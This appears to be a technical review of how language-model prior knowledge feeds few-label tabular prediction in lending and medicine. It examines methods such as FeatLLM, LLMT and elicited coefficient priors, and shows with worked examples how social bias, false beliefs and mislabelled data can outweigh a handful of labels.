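# Social bias and false beliefs in language-model knowledge used for tabular prediction in finance and health care

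## Predicting from tables with few labels, and what a language model adds

Tabular prediction is the estimation of an unknown outcome from a record with named columns, such as a loan application or a set of patient measurements. Banks use it to judge who will repay, and hospitals to judge who is ill. A predictor usually learns from past records with known outcomes, which the field calls labels. Since about 2022 researchers have also turned to large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, for tasks where only a handful of labels exist. Such a model brings prior knowledge: whatever it absorbed about debt, age or blood pressure before it meets the first record. Much of this is sound. Some of it is social bias, a learned association between a group of people and an outcome that leads to unjustified differences in treatment. Some of it is false belief,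 a factual error such as the wrong direction of an effect. ("Belief" is shorthand here for an association that shapes a model's output, and implies nothing about a mind.)

German Credit is a public dataset of loan records for 1,000 bank clients. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) kept nine of its columns: age, sex, job, housing, savings, checking account, amount, duration and purpose. An invented row might describe a 34-year-old woman with a skilled job, a rented flat and little in savings, who wants 3,000 marks over 24 months to buy a car. The label is "good risk" or "bad risk". *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) prints several patient records from a heart-disease dataset. One describes a 55-year-old man with a resting blood pressure of 160, cholesterol of 289, a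 maximum heart rate of 145 and chest pain on exercise. His label is "yes", meaning that an X-ray of his coronary arteries showed disease.

Labels are slow to obtain in both finance and health care. A lender learns whether a loan was good only after months or years of repayments, and never finds out for the applicants it turned away. Medical labels often require a professional's time. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) uses data from sensors in the homes of people with dementia. The sensors record activity continuously, but labelling a urinary tract infection requires a urine analysis, and the study had 371 labelled days from 78 people. Patients can also be scarce. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) cites about 10,000 rare diseases, each affecting very few people.

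### Why four or eight labels are not enough

Researchers call one labelled record a shot, so a 4-shot predictor learns from four. With so few records, coincidences often look like patterns. Suppose the four records are two good loans and two bad ones, and the table has a yes/no column whose entries are coin tosses unrelated to repayment. The column will match the labels perfectly, or perfectly in reverse, with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. In a table with twenty such columns, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. That chance falls to about 15% with eight labels and to less than 0.1% with sixteen. Random numerical columns match more often because the learner can also choose the cut-off. One such column separates two good loans from two bad ones a third of the time. A predictor that relies on these matches overfits, which means it does well on the records it learned from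 and badly on new ones.

The usual yardstick for the damage is the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If s₊ and s₋ are the scores of two such cases,

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋).

An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Han and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum predictor, to four labels from a diabetes dataset. Over three random draws, the AUC averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the result depended mostly on which four patients were drawn. With sixteen labels, the average was 0.73 and the standard deviation was almost zero. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, scored exactly 0.50 with four labels on all eleven datasets in their main comparison.

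Medical statisticians ask for far more records. Their criteria, set out in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, require enough to estimate the overall risk precisely and keep overfitting small. Even ordinary clinical studies often use too few. Of the 94 studies for which the review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* could calculate the minimum, 73% fell below it. By contrast, QRISK3, the heart-risk score used in England, is based on data from about 7.9 million people, according to *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*.

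Outside knowledge can make up part of the shortfall. Someone who knows the subject can say which columns matter, in which direction and roughly from what value, all before seeing any data. Han and colleagues tested the first of these with eight labels. They added irrelevant columns from a census dataset to the heart-disease table and watched the AUC of several methods fall. Their own method, FeatLLM, in which a language model writes the rules, lost the least, and only 1–2% of its rules used the foreign columns. (Columns from closely related data could still mislead it.)

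A language model applies this knowledge through the words in the column names and task description. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, built TabLens, a benchmark of 99 datasets for prediction with few or no labels. Real names and a plain description raised the AUC of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 0.625 to 0.728 with no labels.

### Three ways to use the model

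The most direct method is to have the language model predict each row. Hegselmann and colleagues turned each record into sentences ("The age is 42. The education is Master."), added a yes-or-no question and read off the model's probability for each answer. They used any available labels to train the model further, whereas later work often puts the labelled records in the prompt. Either way, every new applicant or patient requires another run of the model. Han and colleagues timed this at roughly a third to half a second per record, against six millionths of a second for a predictor that uses ready-made rules. The method also leaves only the answers to inspect, and asking the model for reasons is a poor substitute for seeing how it predicts. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) read the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found either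 statements that it would guess or rules that its predictions did not follow.

In a second use, the language model writes rules or features once, and a simple predictor then runs without it. FeatLLM works this way, and so does LLMT, which builds a small decision tree (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *From Prompts to Trees*). In LLMT, the model writes rules such as "age ≥ 20", each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. An ordinary program then builds the tree from the top, taking the rules with the highest scores first and choosing among them the one that best separates the few labelled records. Finally, the model reviews each path through the tree and replaces the answer at its end if its confidence in a different answer exceeds 0.7. A loan officer or a doctor can read the resulting short list of questions, and prediction needs no further calls to the model. However, the labels only select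 and order the rules the model wrote, so they cannot add a rule that it left out.

Statisticians have a third option, which is to ask for coefficient priors. In logistic regression the log-odds of the outcome are a weighted sum of the columns,

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d,

and the model states for each coefficient β a best guess and a standard deviation. Such a guess is an elicited prior. Bayes' rule then moves it towards the data, further when there are more labels or when the stated uncertainty is wide. Capstick and colleagues put the question to the model in 100 phrasings and combined the answers. In the infection study, their predictor reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier than one that started without such knowledge. Here too the language model drops out once the fitting is done. It leaves a table of numbers, in which a clinician can see, and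 dispute, the claim that a given measurement raises the risk.

### Where language models stand in 2026

The table compares the average AUC of GPT-4o-mini predicting row by row, FeatLLM with the same model, and TabPFN-3 Plus on the 24 established datasets in TabLens. TabPFN-3 Plus is a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from synthetic tables instead of text.

| Labels | GPT-4o-mini, row by row | FeatLLM | TabPFN-3 Plus |
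|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.703 | needs labels |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.735 | 0.696 |
| 8 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| 16 | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.772 |
| 32 | 0.786 | 0.766 | 0.814 |
| 64 | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.845 |

The language model starts well ahead, gains little after the first few labels, and loses its lead between 16 and 32 labels. These results call for caution because Grushina and colleagues replace any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. They reason that a user can reverse a ranking that is consistently upside down, but a user without labels can't tell that it is. The replacement also hides what could be the clearest sign of a false belief, since a model that has the direction of an effect backwards scores as though it had it right.

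TabLens tested only small models, but a larger one shows a similar pattern. *TabICLv2* (2026) presents another tabular foundation model and compares it with Claude Opus 4.6 on nine datasets. Claude was more accurate with 8 labels (0.536 against 0.515), but less accurate with 16 (0.541 against 0.586) and 64 (0.606 against 0.659). Garnelo and Czarnecki gave the same Claude model full training sets and no tools. Its accuracy fell as they added columns, while eight classical methods held steady or improved. They also found that it had memorised some famous datasets. When they hid every example of one class from the prompt, Claude still assigned that class almost perfectly for breast cancer and iris flowers. High scores on old public data may therefore come partly from recall.

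Rules do better against older methods. With two labelled examples per class, Qiu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.753 for LLMT over eight datasets, against 0.701 for FeatLLM and 0.676 for logistic regression. On diabetes, the LLMT tree scored 0.662 with two labels, 0.764 with four and 0.770 with 32, so almost all of its gain came by the fourth label. Logistic regression scored 0.542, 0.618 and 0.748 with the same numbers of labels.

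Coefficient priors from language models have a mixed record. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared them with the best priors that use no outside knowledge. On four benchmarks with 20 labels, the language model's priors clearly reduced prediction error on one, reduced it marginally on two, and increased the average error on the fourth. Across 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. A language model is most useful when there are fewer than about 16 labels, which is also when its errors are hardest to detect from the data.

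### Two measures of unequal treatment

The AUC pools everyone, and a predictor can rank well overall while it treats one group badly. Two common measures look at groups directly. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction, such as "approve the loan", and Y = 1 for a positive outcome, such as repayment. Then

statistical parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | men)

equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, men).

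The first compares approval rates among all applicants, the second among those who would repay. A negative value means that women fare worse.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. Consider two predictors, A and B.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves, of all applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | −0.20 |
| A approves, of those who would repay | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 0 |
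| B approves, of all applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |
| B approves, of those who would repay | 50 of 60 | 20 of 40 | −0.33 |

Predictor A fails statistical parity even though it makes no mistakes. Predictor B satisfies statistical parity but rejects half of the creditworthy women and approves 30 women who will default. Whether the statistical parity gap or the equal opportunity gap matters more depends on why repayment rates differ and how much we trust the recorded outcomes. The equal opportunity gap is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct, so it can be distorted by label bias, meaning errors in the records that differ between groups.

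A model can have near-zero values for both gaps and still predict poorly. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge German Credit records without examples, it rated almost everyone a good risk. Both gaps were near zero, but accuracy was close to 50%, so the predictions were almost useless.

### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about these methods has four premises:

1. Language models hold some biased or false beliefs about people, money and disease.
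2. These beliefs enter the rules, features or coefficient guesses that the models supply.
3. A handful of labels does not correct them.
4. People are harmed as a result: a creditworthy applicant gets no loan, or a sick patient no diagnosis.

Han and colleagues raised the main concern in a short statement at the end of the FeatLLM paper, where they wrote that societal biases and misinformation in a model's prior knowledge would affect predictions directly, "even dominating over the observed or collected labeled data samples". They left the analysis of this effect to future work. Two years later, Qiu and colleagues noted that LLMT inherits any biases of its underlying model, and they also left the auditing to others.

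Each premise can fail on its own. A model may repeat a stereotype in conversation but never write it into a rule about loans. Even if a bad rule gets in, it may receive almost no weight once the predictor is fitted to the data. Much of the argument therefore rests on the third premise, prior dominance, which is the claim that predictions follow the model's prior knowledge even where the labels contradict it. Whether they do depends on the method and the number of labels.

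The errors in a language model's coefficient guesses are not random, so asking repeatedly does not average them out. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors of different draws, different phrasings and two companies' models, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer.

The fourth premise raises the question of what to compare the language model with. Without it, a lender or clinic would rely on an erratic predictor fitted to eight records or on a person's judgement, and either may treat people worse. But a belief that holds for most applicants can raise the AUC and still harm the minority for whom it is false.

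## How a model's beliefs become decision rules

A model's belief affects a prediction only if some step of the method turns it into a number. These steps are unusually easy to see in FeatLLM, because Han and colleagues printed the prompt, a full reply from the model and the rules that received the largest weights. The method dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A current model would probably avoid some of the errors below, but its general knowledge would affect the predictions through the same steps.

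### From a remark about men to a score for women

FeatLLM's prompt contains the task as a question, a list of columns with short definitions, and labelled examples written out as sentences. Two instructions follow. The first is to describe in one short sentence how each column relates to the outcome, using "general knowledge and common sense". Han and colleagues meant this step to work without the examples, so that the model would draw fully on its prior knowledge. The second is to write, for each answer, ten conditions that make sense and match the examples. A condition on a category lists the values that satisfy it, and a condition on a number gives a cut-off or a range.

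In the heart-disease example, GPT-3.5 wrote that the disease may be more or less common depending on sex, "with males potentially having a higher risk". A few lines later, it listed "Sex is in [F]" among its ten conditions for "no disease" and "Sex is in [M]" among its ten for "disease". The resulting rule drops the "may" and "potentially" and applies a tendency across a population to every woman, including those who are ill.

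The rule about women can't have come from the labelled records, because the four patients in the prompt, two with disease and two without, were all men.

Several other conditions also have little basis in the examples. Of the ten for "no disease", only the one on blood pressure (below 140) correctly separates the two healthy men from the two ill ones. An age between 40 and 60 counts as evidence of health, yet both ill men are in that range and neither healthy man is. This is also hard to reconcile with the model's own statement that risk rises with age. Another pair of conditions treats ST depression (a dip in the heart's electrical trace during exercise) above 1.0 as a sign of disease. Only one of the four men has such a value, and he is healthy. The pair is still reasonable, because cardiologists do read a deep dip as a warning. Relying little on the examples allowed the rule about women,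 but here it kept a misleading record from affecting the conditions.

A second prompt has the model translate its conditions into a short program, which gives each patient a 1 for every condition that he or she meets and a 0 for every other. (This step is fragile. The generated code failed in 3% of attempts on the heart data and in 40% on the German Credit data, which has many categorical columns.) A small linear predictor then adds up the ones:

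score(k) = Σⱼ max(wₖⱼ, 0) · zₖⱼ

P(disease) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(no) − score(yes)))

Here zₖⱼ is the 0 or 1 for condition j of class k, and wₖⱼ is a weight that the predictor learns from the labelled records. The max keeps this weight from counting against its own class. FeatLLM runs the whole procedure 20 times, shuffling the records and sometimes using only some of the columns or records, and averages the 20 probabilities.

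Suppose every weight is 1. One of the two ill men is 58, with a blood pressure of 160 and a maximum heart rate of 92. He meets seven conditions for disease and four against, so his predicted probability of disease is 0.95. A woman with identical measurements would meet six for and five against, and her predicted probability would be 0.73. Fitting the weights to these four patients can't correct the rule about women, because all four are men and the rule's weight doesn't affect how well the predictor fits them. A second run wouldn't help either, because it would use the same four patients.

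Han and colleagues argue that averaging lets correct rules from other runs compensate for bad ones, and that recurring rules are more likely to be accurate. This is reasonable for slips such as the odd age range, provided they vary from run to run. But a stereotype that the model reproduces consistently will also recur, whether or not it is true. Zou and Liu's repeated coefficient guesses showed the same pattern, with almost identical errors.

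Changing the language model can improve or worsen predictions. When Han and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Google's PaLM 2 and used four labels, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.61 on a dataset of bank customers but rose from 0.53 to 0.59 on a dataset of heart-attack complications.

### Checking the published rules

Han and colleagues listed the three highest-weighted rules for each class in 13 datasets and observed that "each rule intuitively aligns well with the task description". But stereotypes are intuitive too, so this is a weak test. A better test is to look up each column's meaning and direction.

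The documentation makes this easy for the violent-crime task. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) defines every column and gives its correlation with the rate of violent crime in 1,994 American communities. The dataset combines the 1990 census with 1995 crime figures and rescales each column to between 0 and 1. German Credit is also documented. The verdicts below on the other tasks are based on general knowledge.

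| Verdict | Rule | Evidence for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Glucose below 100 | No diabetes | High blood glucose defines the disease |
| Accurate | Chest pain on exercise | Heart disease | A classic symptom |
| Accurate | Share of owner-occupied homes at most 0.4 | High violent crime | Correlation of −0.47 |
| Doubtful | Cholesterol below 200 | No heart disease | Sound medicine, but some records have an impossible 0 |
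| Doubtful | Births to never-married parents at least 0.02 | High violent crime | Right direction, but the column is a count |
| Doubtful | Recent immigration at most 0.2 | Low violent crime | Right direction, but weak and easy to misread |
| Doubtful | More than two existing credits | No credit | The column also counts past loans |
| Doubtful | Machine operator, protective services, clerical or armed forces | Income above $50,000 | Leaves out managers and professionals |
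| Probably false | More than 16 months since last donation | Gives blood | Lapsed donors seldom return |
| False | Lower-quartile rent at least 0.6 | High violent crime | Correlation of −0.25 |
| Probably false | Renting, or living rent-free | No credit | The dataset's category names appear to be wrong |

The first example is births to unmarried parents, a topic that the data connect with crime, but GPT-3.5 chose the wrong column for it. The rule uses the number of such children in a community, which tends to be higher in large cities because they have more children overall. The same dataset has a column for the percentage, which correlates with violent crime at 0.74, against 0.47 for the count. The median community scores 0.01 on the count, and the model set its cut-offs at 0.01 and 0.02, so the rule probably largely separates large communities from small ones.

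The immigration rule has a similar flaw. Its column gives the percentage of immigrants who arrived within the last eight years, not the percentage of all residents who did. A town with ten immigrants, nine of them recent, scores 90% before rescaling, while a city where a third of the people were born abroad may score far lower. The column's correlation with crime is 0.25, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in crime between communities. That correlation compares places, not people, so it doesn't show whether newcomers commit more crime than anyone else. A reader who sees "less recent immigration, less violence" among a predictor's leading rules could easily conclude that they do.

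The rent rule gets the direction of the relationship wrong. Lower-quartile rent is the rent at the top of the cheapest quarter of the rental market, and a value of 0.6 is more than one standard deviation above the average, so the rule flags places where even cheap homes are expensive. Crime tends to be lower in such places, though this is an overall trend and the most expensive ones could be an exception. The model may have misread the column name, RentLowQ, as a measure of low-rent or low-quality housing.

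No racial group appears in the nine leading rules for violent crime, although the share of white residents has one of the strongest correlations in the dataset, −0.68. A rule list that doesn't mention race can still contain racial information.

Two other rules look wrong. In the blood-donation data, "recency" is the number of months since the last donation, so a high value means the person has not donated for a long time. The model may have treated a high value as a sign of a recent donation. In Adult, a dataset of American census records in which about a quarter of people earn more than $50,000, a rule based on being a clerk or machine operator received one of the three largest weights for high income. It is hard to believe that people in these jobs are the likely high earners.

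Even an accurate rule may be one that nobody should use. One of the leading rules for the Adult dataset predicts low income for people who are single, widowed, divorced, separated or living apart from a spouse. These people probably do earn less on average, but a lender who relied on the rule would give all of them lower scores, whatever they earned.

### A credit rule with the labels swapped

The German Credit rules reflect faults in the model's belief, the question and the data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) classifies people as good or bad credit risks based on what they did as borrowers. Han and colleagues instead asked the model whether "this person" receives a credit. That question is about what lenders do, so the best answer would include any prejudice that lenders have. Everyone in the dataset had received a loan, as the UCI Machine Learning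 Repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), shows, so the true answer was "yes" for all 1,000 rows.

The leading rules against an applicant include renting or living rent-free, and having only life insurance or "no known property". A cautious bank clerk might say the same. According to the corrected version of the dataset, though, the 1994 version contains "severe errors in the coding information". A German code table with the same column names, Universität Hamburg's *datei kredit sav variablenbeschreibung und umkodierungen*, suggests where the errors are. It defines the three housing codes differently from the 1994 version, and its two columns of percentages fit the 300 bad and 700 good loans almost exactly.

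| Housing code | Meaning in the 1994 version | Meaning in the Hamburg table | Share of bad loans | Share of good loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rents | Lives rent-free | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| 2 | Owns | Rents | 62.0% | 75.4% |
| 3 | Lives rent-free | Owns | 14.7% | 9.1% |

If the Hamburg meanings are right, renters were the safest borrowers in the sample. About 26% of their loans went bad, compared with 41% for owners and 39% for people who lived rent-free. The sample deliberately overrepresents bad loans, so only the order of these rates matters. The property codes also appear to be reversed. On the Hamburg reading, 21% of loans to people without known property went bad, compared with 44% of loans to owners of houses or land. The corrected version supports this reading because it describes the property codes as rising with the value of what the borrower owns.

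The model's assumption that renters are poor credit risks matched the mislabelled data. If a loan officer copied a rule based on that assumption into a real lending system, where "rent" is labelled correctly, the system would reject the wrong applicants.

### What the weighting removes

Han and colleagues tested their rules against the data by calculating the AUC of each rule as a predictor on its own. They counted a rule as useful if its AUC was above 0.5, then repeated the count for the rules that kept a weight of at least 0.1 after fitting.

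| Dataset | Useful before weighting | Useful after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.643 | 0.802 |
| Heart-attack complications | 0.690 | 0.744 |
| Violent crime | 0.767 | 0.889 |
| Heart disease | 0.800 | 0.924 |
| Diabetes | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.789 | 0.911 |

The weighting clearly helps, but about one in five of the surviving credit rules, and one in four of those for heart-attack complications, still do no better than chance or point the wrong way. Before weighting, the credit rules passed not much more often than random guesses would, since a rule with a randomly chosen direction passes about half the time.

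The pass mark is low, too. For a rule with only the values 0 and 1, the definition of the AUC reduces to

AUC = ½ + ½ (a − b),

where a is the share of its own class that meets the rule and b is the share of the other class. A rule therefore counts as useful if it holds even slightly more often in its own class, and it need not say anything true about the world. The housing rule is a case in point. With the 1994 meanings, it covers codes 1 and 3, which account for 38.0% of bad loans and 24.7% of good ones, so its AUC is 0.57 and it passes. With the Hamburg meanings, the same words cover codes 1 and 2, or 85.3% of bad loans and 91.0% of good ones. The AUC is then 0.47, and the rule fails.

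Names can also mislead by seeming to match the outcome. In the heart-attack data, the task is to tell whether a patient has chronic heart failure. FeatLLM's AUC on this dataset is only 0.53 with four labels and 0.55 with sixteen, even though the top rule for "no" is that a certain column reads "there is no chronic heart failure". That column presumably describes the patient's history before the attack, while the outcome describes what came after.

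A hospital or lender with eight labelled records could not produce a table like this one for its own rules, because the AUC of a single rule is unreliable unless it is calculated from many labelled records. An organization with that many records would have less need of the language model.

### Keeping only the features that raise the score

Some designs test each of the language model's ideas before accepting it. One of the first was CAAFE (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023), in which the model reads a description of the dataset and writes code for new columns, such as a ratio of two existing ones. According to *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025), CAAFE then trains a predictor on the enlarged table and judges the new columns by the predictor's performance.

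LLM-FE, their own method, turns this into a long search. It splits the labelled records into a training part and a validation part and looks for the program T that maximises

E( f(T(X_val)), Y_val ),

where X_val and Y_val are the columns and labels of the validation part, f is a predictor that has learned from the training part after the same transformation, and E is a measure such as accuracy. Programs that beat the best score so far go into a store, and the language model sees some of the highest-scoring ones as examples when it writes the next batch.

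Testing rules on records that the predictor has not seen is a safeguard that FeatLLM lacks. A rule about heart disease in women or renters' debts has to improve predictions on those records. With thousands of labels, a rule that gets the direction of an association wrong will rarely pass this test.

With only a handful of labels, a false rule will often pass a held-out test. Consider a backwards rule that holds for 40% of the class it is supposed to indicate and 60% of the other, so its true AUC is 0.40. In the simplest version of the test, we score the rule by itself on four held-out records of each class. About 17% of the time, it will hold more often in the class it is supposed to indicate, and so appear to work. With 50 records of each class, that falls to about 2%. If a model proposes 20 such rules, three or four will pass the smaller test on average, and in a design like LLM-FE, one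 that passes by chance may then serve as an example for the next batch. The smaller test also leaves eight fewer records for fitting, which is half the labeled data for someone who has sixteen.

These filters do work on much larger datasets, as a recent successor shows. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) have OpenAI's GPT-5.4 propose about 90 features per round, and a cheaper model fills in their values by reading a text that accompanies each row. A selection program then adds up to ten features, one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the AUC most. To guide the next round, they show GPT-5.4 pairs of cases that the current predictor ranks in the wrong order. They tested this on 60,000 to 80,000 labelled rows per dataset. For crowdfunding projects, ten features together raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.764. Eight held-out labels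 could not register a gain this small, because four positive and four negative cases make only 16 pairs, so the AUC can't move by less than 0.03. Despite having so much data, Barlier and Skrlj warn that their language models can carry historical and cultural biases into the features and that the final predictor may amplify them.

*TAROT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for prediction with few labels, prompts GPT-4o-mini to identify related columns from the task description and column names, without any records. The result is a graph in which lines connect the related columns, and a neural network makes its prediction by passing information along those lines. The few labels help revise the graph. TAROT scores each possible line from 0 to 1, deletes GPT-4o-mini's lines that score below 0.2, and adds the five highest-scoring possible lines. A penalty discourages low scores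 for the lines that GPT-4o-mini proposed.

The method outperforms FeatLLM on German Credit, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.56 with four labels and 0.69 against 0.57 with sixteen. On heart disease, it scores 0.89 against 0.76 with four labels. Much of this performance depends on staying close to the language model's graph. When Shi and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from the graph on the heart-attack data, the AUC with four labels fell from 0.57 to 0.51, which is close to chance.

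TAROT's revisions can remove some questionable ideas. When predicting income, GPT-4o-mini had linked sex with race, and the revision deleted that link, but both columns still feed into the prediction. A graph is also harder to challenge than a list of rules. A cardiologist can dispute a rule that includes "Sex is in [F]", but a link between two columns doesn't show the direction of an effect or which group is at a disadvantage.

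More labels would fix the statistical weakness of a validation filter, but the filter would still depend on the labels being right. Suppose that 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men have heart disease, and that doctors record every case in men but only 15 of the 30 cases in women. Sex does not predict illness in this population, so the rule "Sex is in [F]" for no disease has an AUC of exactly 0.50 against the true diagnoses. In the records, women make up 85 of the 155 apparently healthy patients and 15 of the 45 ill ones, which gives the rule an AUC of 0.61. The filter will keep the rule, and a larger validation set with the same errors will only make the evidence for it look stronger. The filter would also discard a feature that correctly identified the 15 missed women, because that feature would lower the score.

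## When the model's beliefs outweigh the data

A language model's prior knowledge is influential if the predictions would change without it. Prior dominance means that the predictions follow this knowledge even when the labels contradict it. Higher scores with real column names are evidence only of influence, because on most public datasets the labels agree with what the names suggest. Testing for dominance requires data where the two conflict.

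It can be reasonable for a model's beliefs to outweigh the data when there are few labels. Data from four patients can easily be misleading about heart disease, so a predictor may be right to ignore them. The model is at fault when it keeps a belief despite having enough labels to show that the belief is wrong.

### Silencing a rule without reversing it

FeatLLM's scoring formula replaces any negative weight with zero. Suppose a run has produced "Sex is in [F]" as evidence for no disease, but the women in the labelled records have the disease more often than the men. Ordinary logistic regression would give the rule a negative weight and so count being a woman as evidence for disease. FeatLLM can only cut the weight to zero, which removes the rule's effect without reversing it. If this were the predictor's only rule and its AUC were 0.40, a negative weight would raise the AUC to 0.60, while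 a weight of zero would give everyone the same score and an AUC of 0.50.

Han and colleagues intended this limit as a safeguard, and it is sensible when there are very few labels. A good rule might hold for 80% of the records in its own class and 30% of those in the other. In a sample of two records from each class, about 5% of such rules will hold more often in the wrong class by chance. With 32 records from each class, this almost never happens, but the limit still applies.

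The labels can also correct a belief through the prompt, where they appear alongside the model's instructions. In another run, the language model may write "Sex is in [F]" as evidence for disease, and that rule can then get a positive weight. Rules do vary between runs. When Han and colleagues matched the rules of two runs as closely as possible, the average correlation between matched rules was only 0.37. But different rules aren't necessarily opposite ones, so this kind of correction depends largely on whether the language model will write a rule that contradicts its general knowledge.

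### Reversing the labels

Han and colleagues tested this on Adult, the census income dataset. They swapped the labels of the training records, so that high earners appeared as low earners and vice versa, and had GPT-3.5 write rules from these records. To isolate the rules, they left out the averaging over 20 runs and the fitted weights, and counted how many conditions each person met. They measured the AUC against the true labels. Rules that fully followed the reversed labels would rank people in reverse order, giving an AUC of 1 minus the usual value.

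| Labels | AUC, correct labels | AUC, reversed labels | Standard deviation, reversed | AUC if rules fully followed the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.639 | 0.225 | 0.163 |
| 8 | 0.835 | 0.714 | 0.185 | 0.165 |
| 16 | 0.845 | 0.668 | 0.186 | 0.155 |
| 32 | 0.842 | 0.659 | 0.186 | 0.158 |
| 64 | 0.841 | 0.561 | 0.174 | 0.159 |

Reversing four labels moved the AUC 29% of the way to a full reversal, and reversing 64 moved it only 41% of the way. The first result is reasonable because four records are weak evidence about income, but 64 records are substantial evidence. Suppose 70% of high earners and 30% of low earners have a degree. After the swap, about 22 of the 32 people labelled as low earners would have one, compared with 10 of the 32 labelled as high earners. So large a gap in the wrong direction would almost never arise by chance, yet the rules still ranked people by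 their true incomes slightly better than chance.

The large standard deviations mean that results varied greatly between runs. Han and colleagues concluded that some runs followed the labels and others the prior knowledge, seemingly at random. If each run had followed only one of them, the standard deviation would have been even larger, about 0.31 with four labels and 0.34 with 64, so many rule sets probably mixed the two. Averaging over many runs, which they recommend, won't help much if most runs follow the prior knowledge.

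The test differs from normal use in two ways. First, it left out the fitted weights, which would have removed the influence of many of the rules that the reversed labels contradicted, so the complete method may follow the labels more closely than the table of results suggests. Second, Han and colleagues reversed all the labels at once. A person who saw graduates with large capital gains listed as low earners would suspect a clerical error. If the model instead had one false belief about an otherwise plausible dataset, the labels would be more credible, but the contradiction would be confined to one column and easier to miss.

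### When the name matters more than the values

Han and colleagues also removed parts of FeatLLM one at a time and averaged the change in AUC over 13 datasets. Two of those parts, the general-knowledge step and the column descriptions, supply prior knowledge, while the fitted weights depend on the labels.

| Labels | Without the general-knowledge step | Without column descriptions | Without fitted weights |
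|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.050 | −0.018 | −0.014 |
| 8 | −0.036 | −0.012 | −0.027 |
| 16 | −0.015 | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| 32 | −0.024 | −0.003 | −0.058 |
| 64 | −0.017 | −0.007 | −0.049 |

With four labels, the general-knowledge step contributes more than three times as much as the weights. From 16 labels onwards, the weights contribute more. This is evidence that the prior knowledge influences predictions. The influence appears mostly good, because removing that knowledge lowers the average score. These results don't show what happens on a task where the general knowledge is wrong.

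In another test, the model's beliefs came closer to outweighing the data. Han and colleagues added columns from the dataset of heart-attack complications to the heart-disease table and filled them with random values, so the names sounded relevant but the columns contained no information. About 7–8% of FeatLLM's rules used these columns, compared with 1–2% for the irrelevant census columns. FeatLLM's performance became unstable, and other methods based on language models lost a good deal of accuracy. Han and colleagues expect the fitted weights to remove most of these rules when there are many labels, such as 64.

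Names can even override the identity of a column. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026), language models chose the most useful columns of a table after seeing the names and a summary of each column, but not how the columns related to the outcome. The experimenters then moved the names of a housing dataset onto the wrong columns. They measured the overlap between the old and new choices as the number of columns in both divided by the number in either. Judged by name, the overlap was 0.363. Judged by the actual data, it was zero, so the models had kept choosing some of the same names and not one of the same columns. (Changing the names can also change how many columns a model picks, so a fair comparison has to hold that number fixed.)

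Correct column names don't always help either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) re-examined the column-name test that Hegselmann and colleagues published for TabLLM. On German Credit, TabLLM scored 0.09 higher with the original names than with altered ones, but 0.13 lower than with the values alone. The values-only version also dropped the surrounding sentences, so the names may not account for the whole 0.13 difference.

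### How long a wrong coefficient lasts

Coefficient priors allow the labels to reverse a belief, and we can calculate how many records that takes. A linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the columns. Suppose the columns are standardised and uncorrelated (an orthogonal design), and the noise in the outcome has variance s². Let β be the true value of one coefficient. With n records and no outside knowledge, least squares gives an estimate z of β that is correct on average and has variance s²/n.

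The language model supplies a best guess m with variance t². Bayes' rule averages the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

estimate = (z · n/s² + m · 1/t²) / (n/s² + 1/t²)

Since z equals β on average, the expected estimate is

β + (m − β) · s² / (s² + n·t²).

The last fraction is the share of the prior's error that remains. It starts at 1 and shrinks as records accumulate, but slowly if the model was confident (small t²).

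Suppose s² = 1, t² = 0.04, and the true coefficient is −0.2, but the language model's estimate is +0.4, which has the wrong sign.

| Records | Surviving share of the error | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.86 | +0.32 |
| 8 | 0.76 | +0.25 |
| 16 | 0.61 | +0.17 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 200 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

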